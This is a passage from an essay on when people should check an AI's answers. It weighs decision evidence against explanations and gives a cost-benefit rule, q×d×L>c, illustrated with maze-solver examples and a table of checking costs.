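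Evidence about the decision itself may be more useful than an account of the AI's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest providing medical literature, or diagrams of heart sounds that doctors already know how to read. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study of clinicians who had no time to examine an explanation for each patient and wanted evidence that the tool had passed clinical tests. That evidence can show how often to expect errors, though it can't verify a single diagnosis.

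#### Other uses for explanations

Explanations have purposes besides helping someone judge one answer. A developer may want to know whether an AI relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. An auditor may need to know whether a bank's system used information that the law forbids. For these purposes, an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the AI reached its answers.

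Fok and Weld exclude such uses from their theory, so they are not counterexamples to it.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than the effort it takes. Let q be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, d the share of wrong answers that the check catches, and L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, minus the cost of correcting it. If the check costs c and never leads the person to reject a right answer, it is worthwhile when

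q × d × L > c.

The bonuses in the fourth maze study show how much L matters. Participants earned about 20 cents a minute for taking part. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a check catches every error with no further effort, checking a maze worth 50 cents saves 10 cents on average, the pay for 30 seconds of work. Checking a maze worth 1 cent saves 0.2 cents, the pay for 0.6 seconds. It may therefore be sensible to accept the AI's answer on the 1-cent mazes without checking it.

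With one-sided verifiability, a "yes" is easier to check than a "no", and the two may also have different error rates. The next table uses the two solvers from the earlier example with 1,000 mazes, half of which had a way out. The better solver was wrong in 9% of its "no" answers, and the worse one in 44%. Suppose 20% of proposed paths are illegal, acting on a wrong answer wastes 60 minutes, and every check catches all errors.

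| AI's answer | Probability that it fails the check | Average saving | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", with a path | 20% | 12 minutes | 1 minute | Yes |
| "No" from the better solver | 9% | 5.5 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| "No" from the worse solver | 44% | 27 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes |
| "No" from the better solver, with a wall to check | 9% | 5.5 minutes | 1 minute | Yes |

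The better solver is equally accurate in the second and fourth rows. The only difference is that pointing to a wall reduces the check from a full search of the maze to a minute's inspection, which is enough to make it worthwhile.

The first row treats every illegal path as a wrong answer. In practice, the person should reject only the path, not the answer, and count any further search as part of the work of checking.

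The person checking an answer may also not be the one who suffers from a mistake. An employee who has a minute for each case may rightly see no personal benefit in a ten-minute check, even if a customer would lose far more from a mistake. The employer would have to allow time for the check or make it quicker, because a better explanation alone won't change what the employee stands to gain.

The hardest number to estimate is usually q. One way to estimate it is to check a random sample of the AI's answers thoroughly and calculate separate error rates for "yes" and "no" answers. Those rates can then be used to decide which of the remaining answers to check. Setting such a rule in advance is better than relying on a feeling of having thought hard enough. In the experiment with biographies, people accepted far more wrong answers as the decisions grew harder, but the 91 who answered a follow-up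 survey did not report giving the AI's suggestions significantly more or less thought.
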